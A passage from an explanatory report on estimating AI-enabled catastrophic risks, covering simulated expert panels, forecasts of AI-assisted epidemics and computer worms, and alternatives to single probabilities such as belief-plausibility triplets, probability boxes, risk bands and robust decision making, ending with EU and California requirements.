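These are good results, and two freely downloadable LLMs did about as well. But the panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. Fitting curves to them as if they were 90% ranges would make a model's results look far too certain.

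The researchers also tested which information the panels relied on. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on Cybench and CyberGym, where it became negative. Most of the improvement came from revealing the AI systems' names, and describing the benchmarks made little difference. The panels therefore relied mainly on what the LLMs knew about how the systems compare. On CyberGym, the largest error occurred when the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see, which is the situation forecasters face with each new generation of AI.

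#### Why agreement with humans is not accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts: SaferAI's pilot on malware, a study of ransomware, and one of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on quantities with no upper limit.

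This agreement would be strong evidence if the human estimates were known to be accurate, but no one can check most of them. Suppose the true chance that an attack succeeds is 80%, the human experts say 40%, and the LLM says 42%. The LLM would appear to be within two points of the right answer when it is 38 points away. Since LLMs learn from the same reports and articles that experts read, they could easily repeat the experts' mistakes. In SaferAI's pilot, two human groups disagreed with each other, and the LLM closely matched only one of them.

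In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and traced a consistent gap between the human and simulated panels to a question that did not make clear what the panel should assume. After they clarified the question, the two panels' estimates were consistent. This is a good use of a simulated panel, because it can repeat a study in minutes and reveal badly worded questions before human experts see them. But researchers who look for unclear wording only when the answers differ will tend to increase agreement without necessarily increasing accuracy.

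Lorenz and Fritz accept that agreement can support an estimate but not prove it. Their minimum requirements are accuracy on questions with known answers and a sensible response to new evidence. SaferAI's simulated experts would be more convincing if they could also accurately estimate quantities that someone later measures, such as the number of ransomware victims next year.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

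*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The researchers asked for the total yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rather than asking about each step of an attack.

The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The median fell to 0.4% if LLMs had these abilities but their developers added safeguards and companies that make DNA to order had to screen it for dangerous sequences.

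If these annual risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 3% at the baseline rate, 14% with the new abilities, and 4% with the abilities and the protections. By the median expert's estimates, the protections would remove most of the added risk. But the 0.4% estimate combines safeguards with DNA screening, so it doesn't show how much each would achieve alone.

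The median respondent expected LLMs to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but when the researchers then compared the two, LLMs had already reached that level. The experts were therefore wrong by years about one of the conditions in their forecast.

This result does not by itself show that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts considered several abilities, and LLMs had met the condition the researchers tested. An expert who imagined LLMs reaching this level after 2030 might also have imagined more capable AI systems in general, or better defences against epidemics, so the same result in an earlier year could mean a different level of risk. The researchers could find out whether it does by asking the experts for new estimates now that the result is known.

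Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is a very slow way to test the estimates. Ten years without one would favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over a risk of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

### AI-enabled computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, considered worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Either could have been much worse, because WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

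They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is developing an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Both 2017 worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. This is good evidence that a lack of exploits had been holding the attackers back. It is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do with them, since states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. However, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to infect, so at least some people would probably be willing to do so again.

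#### Two ways to estimate the same risk

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. They considered one scenario in which AI stopped improving and another in which a study at the end of 2025 found that AI allowed 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, respondents assumed that developers had released the AI systems for anyone to download, with no safeguards.

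GovAI collected estimates of both the parts and the total, as Fabien Roger had proposed to SaferAI. In the first approach, a model combined attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do. The added AI ability increased the expected damage from the year's first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide ranges.

In the second approach, respondents estimated the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled with the AI ability. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Both approaches suggest a large increase, but their dollar figures aren't directly comparable because the model counts only the first major worm, while the direct estimates include every worm in the year.

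The median experts, the median superforecasters and the two researchers roughly agreed on the total risk, but respondents disagreed a lot about its parts. They differed most on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable medium-skilled attackers were. SaferAI's team had expected experts to agree more readily on narrow questions than on the total.

One explanation is that the disagreements about the parts cancel out. Another is that the respondents had all read an earlier version of the GovAI report before answering. If the report influenced their sense of the risk's size, their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems. GovAI could test this by giving some respondents the historical facts without the analysis.

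Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk. Developers could keep their AI systems on their own servers with safeguards, or give trusted defenders four months of access before releasing the systems to everyone. The median respondent in both groups expected each policy to help, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough to fix vulnerable software.

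Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, and the small sample and fragmentary evidence justify that caution. Their study is more convincing as a reason to test AI systems for this ability than as an estimate of the damage.

### Which forecasts has anyone tested?

Experts and superforecasters in the worm study also forecast when AI would give hackers the ability described in its second scenario. The median forecast was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than earlier ones. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. They do not think AI has reached their threshold, because at the time they wrote, Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

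The risk estimates cannot be tested directly against worm damage in 2026, because each one applies only under a specific scenario. AI has improved, so the first scenario did not happen. The second required a study showing that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits, and AI systems without safeguards that anyone could download. A year with no major worm would not disprove either estimate. To make such forecasts easier to test, researchers could also ask for an unconditional estimate and score it at the end of the year.

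SaferAI's results for the October 2025 level are also becoming outdated quickly. The LLM GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. The best published BountyBench result rose from 5% to 12.5% during 2025. AI systems have since become better at writing exploits, so the October 2025 results probably understate how much today's leading systems could help attackers. Developers can update the results by testing new systems on both benchmarks. But once a system solves all the tasks, the risk models will give the same damage estimate for every more capable system, and SaferAI will need harder benchmarks and new expert estimates.

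A newer benchmark score would update the model's input without testing its output. Testing the output would require measuring how much more damage attackers do with AI, and yearly totals are a poor guide to that. Murray and colleagues note that the average payout to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the group. If AI had doubled those payouts in the same period, the average would still have been two-thirds lower than in a year without AI or police action, and the total would not have revealed AI's effect.

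A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give half of a group of security testers access to an AI system, have everyone attack copies of the same company network, and compare the success rates at each step with the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues would like to see such studies, but point out that they are expensive and can measure only the effects of existing AI systems. Such experiments would also be impractical for some scenarios, such as state espionage, because researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers. But an experiment on an ordinary ransomware attack could test several of the experts' probabilities without waiting for data from more real attacks.

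## What can be used when no single probability distribution is justified?

Analysts can report evidence and ignorance separately, calculate bounds that hold for many distributions, sort risks into broad bands, or look for a decision that works acceptably under many models. Experts claim less with any of these methods than they would with a full distribution, but the results are less definite and sometimes too vague to guide a decision.

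### Should anyone use probabilities here?

The main objection to a precise distribution is that it implies knowledge nobody has. Suppose an expert knows only that the yearly probability of some catastrophe is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An analyst who treats every value in that range as equally likely would report an even chance that the probability is above 5%. An analyst who gives equal weight to each factor of ten would report an even chance that it is above 1%. The expert's answer justifies neither distribution, although both seem like neutral descriptions of ignorance.

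Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, wants to remove probability from the definition of risk, and Lohn cites him to support using other tools. The glossary in Deep South Challenge's *Decision making in our Uncertain World* (2023) follows Aven and colleagues in defining risk as consequences, good or bad, and the uncertainties about them. Under this definition, probability is only one way to describe uncertainty, and analysts have to show that it suits their evidence.

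In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify three ways forecasters could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. They could count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. They could calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

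Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies doing so. They object to governments using these forecasts, because a government should be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden.

They also argue that a good track record would not show whose forecasts to trust. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

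This number depends heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the argument still holds for extinction forecasts.

Bayesians reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a company could pay $1 million for a safeguard that would prevent an attack costing $100 million. If it wants to minimise its expected costs, it should buy the safeguard when the probability of the attack is above 1%. A company that declines is acting as if the probability were lower, but nobody can criticise that probability if the company never states it.

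*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that modellers can update with new evidence. It also warns that people tend to rely too heavily on numbers, especially precise ones. But avoiding explicit probabilities can also mislead. In climate research, analysing only a few projections or treating them all as equally likely can underestimate risks and hide deep uncertainty, according to *A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties*.

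The Bayesians are right that refusing to give a probability does not avoid a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and a reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but this is a political principle and does not show that the risk is low.

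However, the company's decision implies only whether its estimate is above or below 1%, not a precise number or a full distribution. A doctoral researcher quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests starting with decision thresholds, because a probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions. An analyst can then ask whether the evidence puts the risk clearly on one side of the threshold, which often takes less knowledge than specifying a full distribution.

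### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's alternative comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. It gives each event a Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and a Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For Lohn's die, with one starred face, two blank ones and three hidden ones, Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the hidden faces, and it would disappear if someone looked at them.

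Lohn also gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation justifies 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt, but it does not justify 20% Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person. With no other evidence, the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

An expert can then express their view of a catastrophe as a triplet: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. These add up to 1, so the triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

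Lohn's triplet divides up the evidence about a single yes-or-no outcome, whereas the numbers in a three-point estimate, such as SaferAI's 20/50/90 for execution, all describe one success rate and do not have to add up to 1. If an analyst treated 20% as Belief and 90% as Plausibility, the triplet would be [0.2, 0.1, 0.7], which does not include the best guess of 50%.

To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for the event by the total certainty for and against it, leaving out ignorance. The die gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. Many triplets can give the same probability, so an expert who says "25%" could mean very different things:

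| What the expert might mean by "25%" | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complete, and most of it is against a catastrophe | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| There is almost no evidence either way | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| There is some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, the expert uses "25%" to mean Belief. Lohn's formula would convert that triplet into a probability of 100%, and would do the same for [0.001, 0, 0.999], which represents hardly any evidence. An analyst could instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, but the middle row would then give a probability of about 50%, not 25%. Converting triplets back into probabilities therefore requires an assumption about the unknown part, and the method was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

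The triplets are more useful for finding out why people disagree. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. The groups' arguments suggest that they also differ in Belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle whether they do.

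Experts need to answer only two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. The decision-maker then receives two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, instead of one. If both are 25%, the company with a 1% threshold should buy its safeguard. If Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, the company can't decide from the numbers alone. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy. But almost any unstudied disaster would have high Plausibility, so a government that acted on Plausibility alone would direct its spending toward the dangers it knew least about.

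#### Combining experts who conflict

Combining triplets is harder than collecting them. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen, and then has to choose a rule for combining the triplets.

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both first calculate how much the experts conflict. If each expert's remaining weight is assigned to no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% but raises Plausibility to 32%.

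| How the analyst treats the remainders | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

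The same two answers can therefore give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Most of that difference comes from how the analyst treats the remainders, and that part would disappear if the experts gave full triplets.

Severe conflict between experts is a bigger problem. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next AI disaster will be a pandemic and 1% certain that it will be a cyberattack. Another is 99% certain that it will be a war and 1% certain that it will be a cyberattack. The cyberattack is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule instead gives 99.99% ignorance, which is more sensible but provides almost no guidance on what to prepare for. Lohn acknowledges that these strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. When experts conflict this much, it would be better to publish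 their triplets separately.

Lohn leaves open whether Belief and Plausibility would be more or less accurate than probabilities. Analysts have had less practice with them, but it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claims are true. His main aim is clearer communication, and the method is most convincing for that purpose.

### Probability boxes

A probability box puts bounds on a whole distribution. For each level of damage, it gives the lowest and highest probability that the damage will exceed that level.

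An analyst can use a three-point estimate to calculate bounds on the mean and on the chance of exceeding a given level of damage. In the earlier example, an expert estimated damage of $0.1 million, $1 million and $50 million. If the lowest and highest figures are absolute limits, the analyst can assume only that the curve has a single peak at $1 million, rather than choosing a triangular or PERT curve. The mean is then at least $0.55 million, which occurs if the probability is spread evenly between $0.1 million and $1 million, and at most $25.5 million, which occurs if it is spread evenly between $1 million and $50 million. The chance of damage above $10 million is between 0% and 82%, and the chance of damage above $40 million is between 0% and 20%.

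These bounds are wide because the three numbers only loosely constrain the shape of the distribution. The triangular mean of $17 million and the PERT mean of $9 million both fall within them. An analyst who reports only one of these means hides how much the result depends on the choice of distribution.

Bounds can also show how much the probability of two events both happening depends on how they are related. Suppose an attack requires two steps, one with a 10% to 30% chance of success and the other with a 20% to 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is between 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

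If one step has a 30% chance of success and another has a 50% chance, but nobody knows how they are related, the chance that both succeed is between 0% and 30%. In 100 attempts, the first step would succeed in 30 and the second in 50. Both succeed in 30 attempts if the second step succeeds whenever the first does, and in none if their successes never overlap. In general, for probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

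If the company with the 1% threshold faced this attack and the steps were independent, it should buy the safeguard, because even 2% exceeds the threshold. If the relationship between the steps were unknown, the bounds would not be enough to decide. The company would then learn more from finding out how the steps are related than from slightly narrowing the ranges.

SaferAI's conditional questions avoid this problem. If the 20% to 50% range is for the second step given that the first has succeeded, the bounds of 2% and 15% hold however the steps, or the expert's errors on them, are related. A simulation that drew evenly and independently from the two ranges would give only a 5% chance that the attack's success rate is above 12%, a claim the expert never made.

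Instead of a distribution, experts can give a lower and upper bound that they are sure contain the true value of each input. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain the true overall value if those bounds are right. This condition is hard to meet because experts' ranges are usually too narrow. The resulting range also becomes too wide to be useful when an attack has many steps. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, each with a success rate between 20% and 90%, the overall rate could be anything from 0.03% to 59%.

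### Order-of-magnitude bands

Experts who can't give reliable limits may still be able to say roughly how large a risk is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to choose from broad bands, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would look more precise than they are. The framework adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, and comes with a spreadsheet for applying it.

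The framework has nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 (probabilities from 50% down to about 9%), and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Six severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A fixed table converts each of the 54 combinations of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

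Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, connections to the outside world and possible effects on society. For each scenario, they break the path to harm into steps, estimate likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. When team members disagree, they compare reasons and then use the highest estimate that remains. The decision-maker receives a report card with the highest risk level in each category and a table showing how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity.

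Wisakanto and colleagues choose broad coverage over detailed analysis of a few threats. This makes them less likely to miss scenarios, since assessors can make rough estimates for many more scenarios than SaferAI could model in detail.

Broad bands can hide large improvements, though. Reducing the probability of a $100 million attack from 50% to 10% would cut expected damage by $40 million, but both probabilities are in the top band. Uncertainty also grows when analysts combine bands. If three steps must all succeed and each is in the top band, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.08% to 12.5%.

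Using the highest estimate is a sensible precaution against understating a risk, but it makes the result depend on the number of assessors and scenarios, because adding more can raise the maximum but never lower it. A system with fifty scenarios at the highest level also gets the same headline result as a system with one, so readers also need to see the table of scenarios.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety policies for reducing complex risks to coarse categories. Their own bands also lose detail, but are easier to check because they have defined numerical ranges. The bands are most useful for screening. The company with the 1% threshold can act on a risk in the top band, because even 9% is far above its threshold. If the risk is in a band that includes 1%, it needs a more precise method.

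### Robust decision making

Robust decision making compares options across many models to find one that performs acceptably in all or most of them. Shortridge and Guikema (2016), in *Scenario Discovery with Multiple Criteria*, include it among methods that identify a system's vulnerabilities and find robust alternatives. The method uses simulation, but analysts do not have to agree in advance on how likely each model is to be right.

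Suppose a developer can release an AI system without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or delay it. The safeguards cost $20 million and prevent 90% of the damage, while a delay costs $150 million and prevents all of it. Three models put the damage without safeguards at $10 million, $50 million and $2 billion. The table shows the total of costs and damage, using these invented numbers.

| Option | Mild model | Moderate model | Severe model |
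|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $10 million | $50 million | $2,000 million |
| Release with safeguards | $21 million | $25 million | $220 million |
| Delay | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |

Releasing with safeguards is a robust choice because its total is never more than $70 million above the best option's. This difference, called regret, can reach $140 million for delaying and $1,850 million for releasing without safeguards.

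People who disagree about the models might still agree on the safeguards. Suppose one person gives the severe model a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 25%, and both give the rest to the mild model. The first would prefer to release without safeguards, but would expect adding them to cost only about $9 million more. The second would expect the safeguards to save about $437 million.

The result still depends on what counts as robust. A developer that wants the lowest worst-case total should delay, because $150 million is less than $220 million. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards would fail that test because they add $11 million in the mild model, although they save $1,780 million in the severe one. The reader who replied to their essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

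Different methods can also favour different decisions. In *Risk assessment under deep uncertainty*, Shortridge, Aven and Guikema (2017) applied robust decision making, probability bounds and a qualitative method to the same simple problem and found that the methods' implications were not always consistent.

In robust decision making, experts supply plausible models and estimate how each option would perform in them. The decision-maker uses these estimates to learn when each option would fail. In this example, delaying is better than using safeguards only if the damage without safeguards would exceed $1.3 billion. The developer can then focus on investigating whether damage that large is realistic.

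The method gives little guidance when the choice of models determines the answer. If analysts add a model in which any release leads to human extinction, a developer that wants to avoid the worst case will always delay, however weak the evidence for that model. If they leave it out, they are treating its probability as negligible without saying so. In a discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, the author, who supports these methods, accepted that choosing scenarios involves judgement. Planners have used such methods most often in water planning, according to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*. Water planners can compare a model of a river with records of past floods and droughts, but AI modellers have no past catastrophes to compare their models with.

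A developer can rely less on its initial choice of models by planning to change course. Deep South Challenge describes a "dynamic adaptive plan", in which planners choose the next step from a set of predefined actions as new information arrives. The developer could release its system to a few customers with safeguards, and withdraw it if attacks increased by a certain amount. This would work well for fraud or ransomware, where early losses are small and frequent enough to serve as a warning. It would protect much less against a catastrophe not preceded by smaller incidents.

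## Which safety decisions can these figures support?

Figures built on expert estimates can help people decide what to study next and judge which safeguard prevents more damage within a single scenario. They can't yet show that a risk is below a fixed limit, because the errors that cancel out when two safeguards are compared don't cancel out when a figure is compared with a limit.

### Choosing what to measure next

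Better information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision, so the input with the widest range is not always the one to study. Suppose a safeguard would halve the damage from some attack, and experts think the damage is equally likely to be $20 million or $200 million a year. The safeguard would save either $10 million or $100 million, or $55 million on average, so a developer should buy it if it costs $30 million. If the developer could first learn the true damage from a study, it would skip the safeguard in the milder case, saving $20 million, and still buy it in the more severe case, saving nothing. The study is therefore worth up to $10 million. If the safeguard cost only $5 million, the developer should buy it in either case, so the study would be worth nothing even though the damage would be just as uncertain.

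Analysts can find the inputs that cause most of the uncertainty if only the relative widths of the ranges are right, as in the earlier comparison of attack steps. On a logarithmic scale, an input contributes the same share of the uncertainty even if experts put its whole range ten times too high. But analysts will overlook anything the model leaves out. SaferAI set the chance of an unlisted route to zero, so varying the model's inputs would never lead analysts to study unlisted routes.

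Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when the estimates come from different sources. One measure of importance is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which an analyst could add the inputs. A stable ranking shows that a model is coherent, but not that it is accurate.

A small experiment can greatly narrow the range for an uncertain step. SaferAI's range for execution runs from 20% to 90%. If hired testers got their code to run in 30 of 40 attempts, the 90% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 62% to 84%. That result would apply only to the kind of network they attacked, so the modeller would still need judgement to extend it to other firms.

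### Ranking safeguards

An error that multiplies the estimated benefit of every safeguard by the same factor doesn't change how the safeguards rank. Suppose one safeguard prevents 40% of successful ransomware attacks and another prevents 25%. If the experts have overestimated the cost of each attack fourfold, both estimated savings are four times too high, but the first safeguard is still better.

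A shared bias can reverse the ranking of safeguards when they apply to attacks with different numbers of steps. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a one-step fraud and 1,000 at a five-step attack. Each success costs $1 million, and the developer can block only one of the two. Experts estimate a 10% chance of success for the fraud and 50% for each step of the longer attack, but the true chances are all 1.4 times those estimates.

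| | Damage from the fraud | Damage from the five-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the experts' estimates | $100 million | $31 million |
| With the true success rates | $140 million | $168 million |

The experts underestimated every step by the same factor of 1.4. Correcting this multiplies the estimated damage by 1.4 for the fraud, which has one step, and by 1.4^5, or about 5.4, for the longer attack, which has five. Using their original estimates, they would block the fraud when they should block the longer attack.

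When safeguards differ in price, an error in the expected damage can also reverse their ranking. If the expected damage is $180 million, a $40 million safeguard that prevents half of it has a net benefit of $50 million, and a $10 million safeguard that prevents 30% has a net benefit of $44 million. If the true damage is a third as high, the first safeguard loses $10 million and the second gains $8 million.

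Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still rank the same safeguards as best. They regard this agreement as a good sign, and it is when the models have different sources. But two models that both used the experts in the fraud example would produce the same wrong ranking.

### Comparing the risk with and without a safeguard

Errors in inputs that a safeguard leaves unchanged cancel out of the percentage reduction, as in the earlier example of an overstated number of attackers, but errors in the estimate of how well the safeguard works do not. Suppose a developer believes its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but it stops 95%. The filter prevents almost as much damage as the developer expects, but the remaining damage is five times what the developer expects. An estimate can therefore be good enough to justify buying the filter but far too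 inaccurate to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A safeguard might also not be switched on everywhere. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of them never pass through it, the remaining damage is about three times what the developer expects. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left these filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But a modeller who assumed that the filters covered everyone would have been wrong, and asking more biologists would not have revealed the mistake.

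Modellers should also use the same random draws to simulate damage with and without a safeguard. In the earlier worked example, expected damage averaged $120 million, with a standard deviation of $38 million. Suppose a safeguard always halves the damage. If the analyst simulated the two cases separately and paired the draws at random, about 8% of the pairs would show more damage with the safeguard than without it. With the same draws, every pair would show the damage falling by half.

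### Declaring a risk below an absolute limit

In aviation, engineers can check each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically against a numerical limit of one failure per billion flight hours. The limit does not apply to crashes in general. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by system failures, so they set a target of one per ten million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

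Engineers can check a figure this small without waiting for a catastrophe, because they can measure how often individual parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers also look for anything that could disable both systems at once, such as a shared power supply. Airlines then fly many aircraft of the same design, and investigators examine any crashes.

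The calculation can still miss a danger. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. People discovered the mistake quickly because crashes are so visible.

AI risk modellers have few of these advantages. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence works, whereas worn parts fail at random. Developers also replace their AI systems so often that no version builds up a long record.

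Aviation uses probabilities, but its rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of probabilities and firm guarantees in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and finance. AI developers struggle to give such guarantees because they train their systems instead of designing them part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems that can be proven safe.

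#### Mean, median or upper percentile?

A numerical limit is incomplete until the regulator specifies which summary of the distribution has to be below it. If the limit is on the chance of a catastrophe, the right summary is the mean, as critics of "Dissolving AI Risk" pointed out. A regulator who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below the limit should use the 95th percentile. The median suits neither purpose, because it would stay the same even if the worst cases became a thousand times more likely to end in catastrophe.

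The 95th percentile is usually a stricter test than the mean, but not always. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10 and a 96% chance that it is 1 in a million. The 95th percentile is 1 in a million, but the mean is about 1 in 250. For catastrophic risks, it would be sensible to require both to be below the limit.

The result also depends on how much we trust the experts' ranges. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, and an expert gives the range from the earlier rare-risk example, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and endpoints of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The table shows the results for a lognormal curve.

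| How often ranges like this contain the true value | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 520 |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 260 |
| 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 110 |

The median is below the limit in every row. The mean is below it only if coverage is at least about 72%. The 95th percentile equals the limit if the expert is perfectly calibrated and exceeds it if the expert is at all overconfident. In the studies described earlier, professionals' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, and people's 90% ranges typically contained it about half the time. The same AI system could therefore pass or fail depending on which of these studies the analyst considers most relevant. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions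 and upper-bound estimates.

### What do the EU and California require?

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU code to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Those who follow its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, develop scenarios for each risk, model it, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

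AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls these duties a major advance over current practice. They are an advance, but developers can fulfil them without giving any numbers, because the code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

Developers that sign the code also choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They normally have to define tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must then include a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose experts' 90% ranges have contained the truth only 70% of the time would have good reason to widen those ranges.

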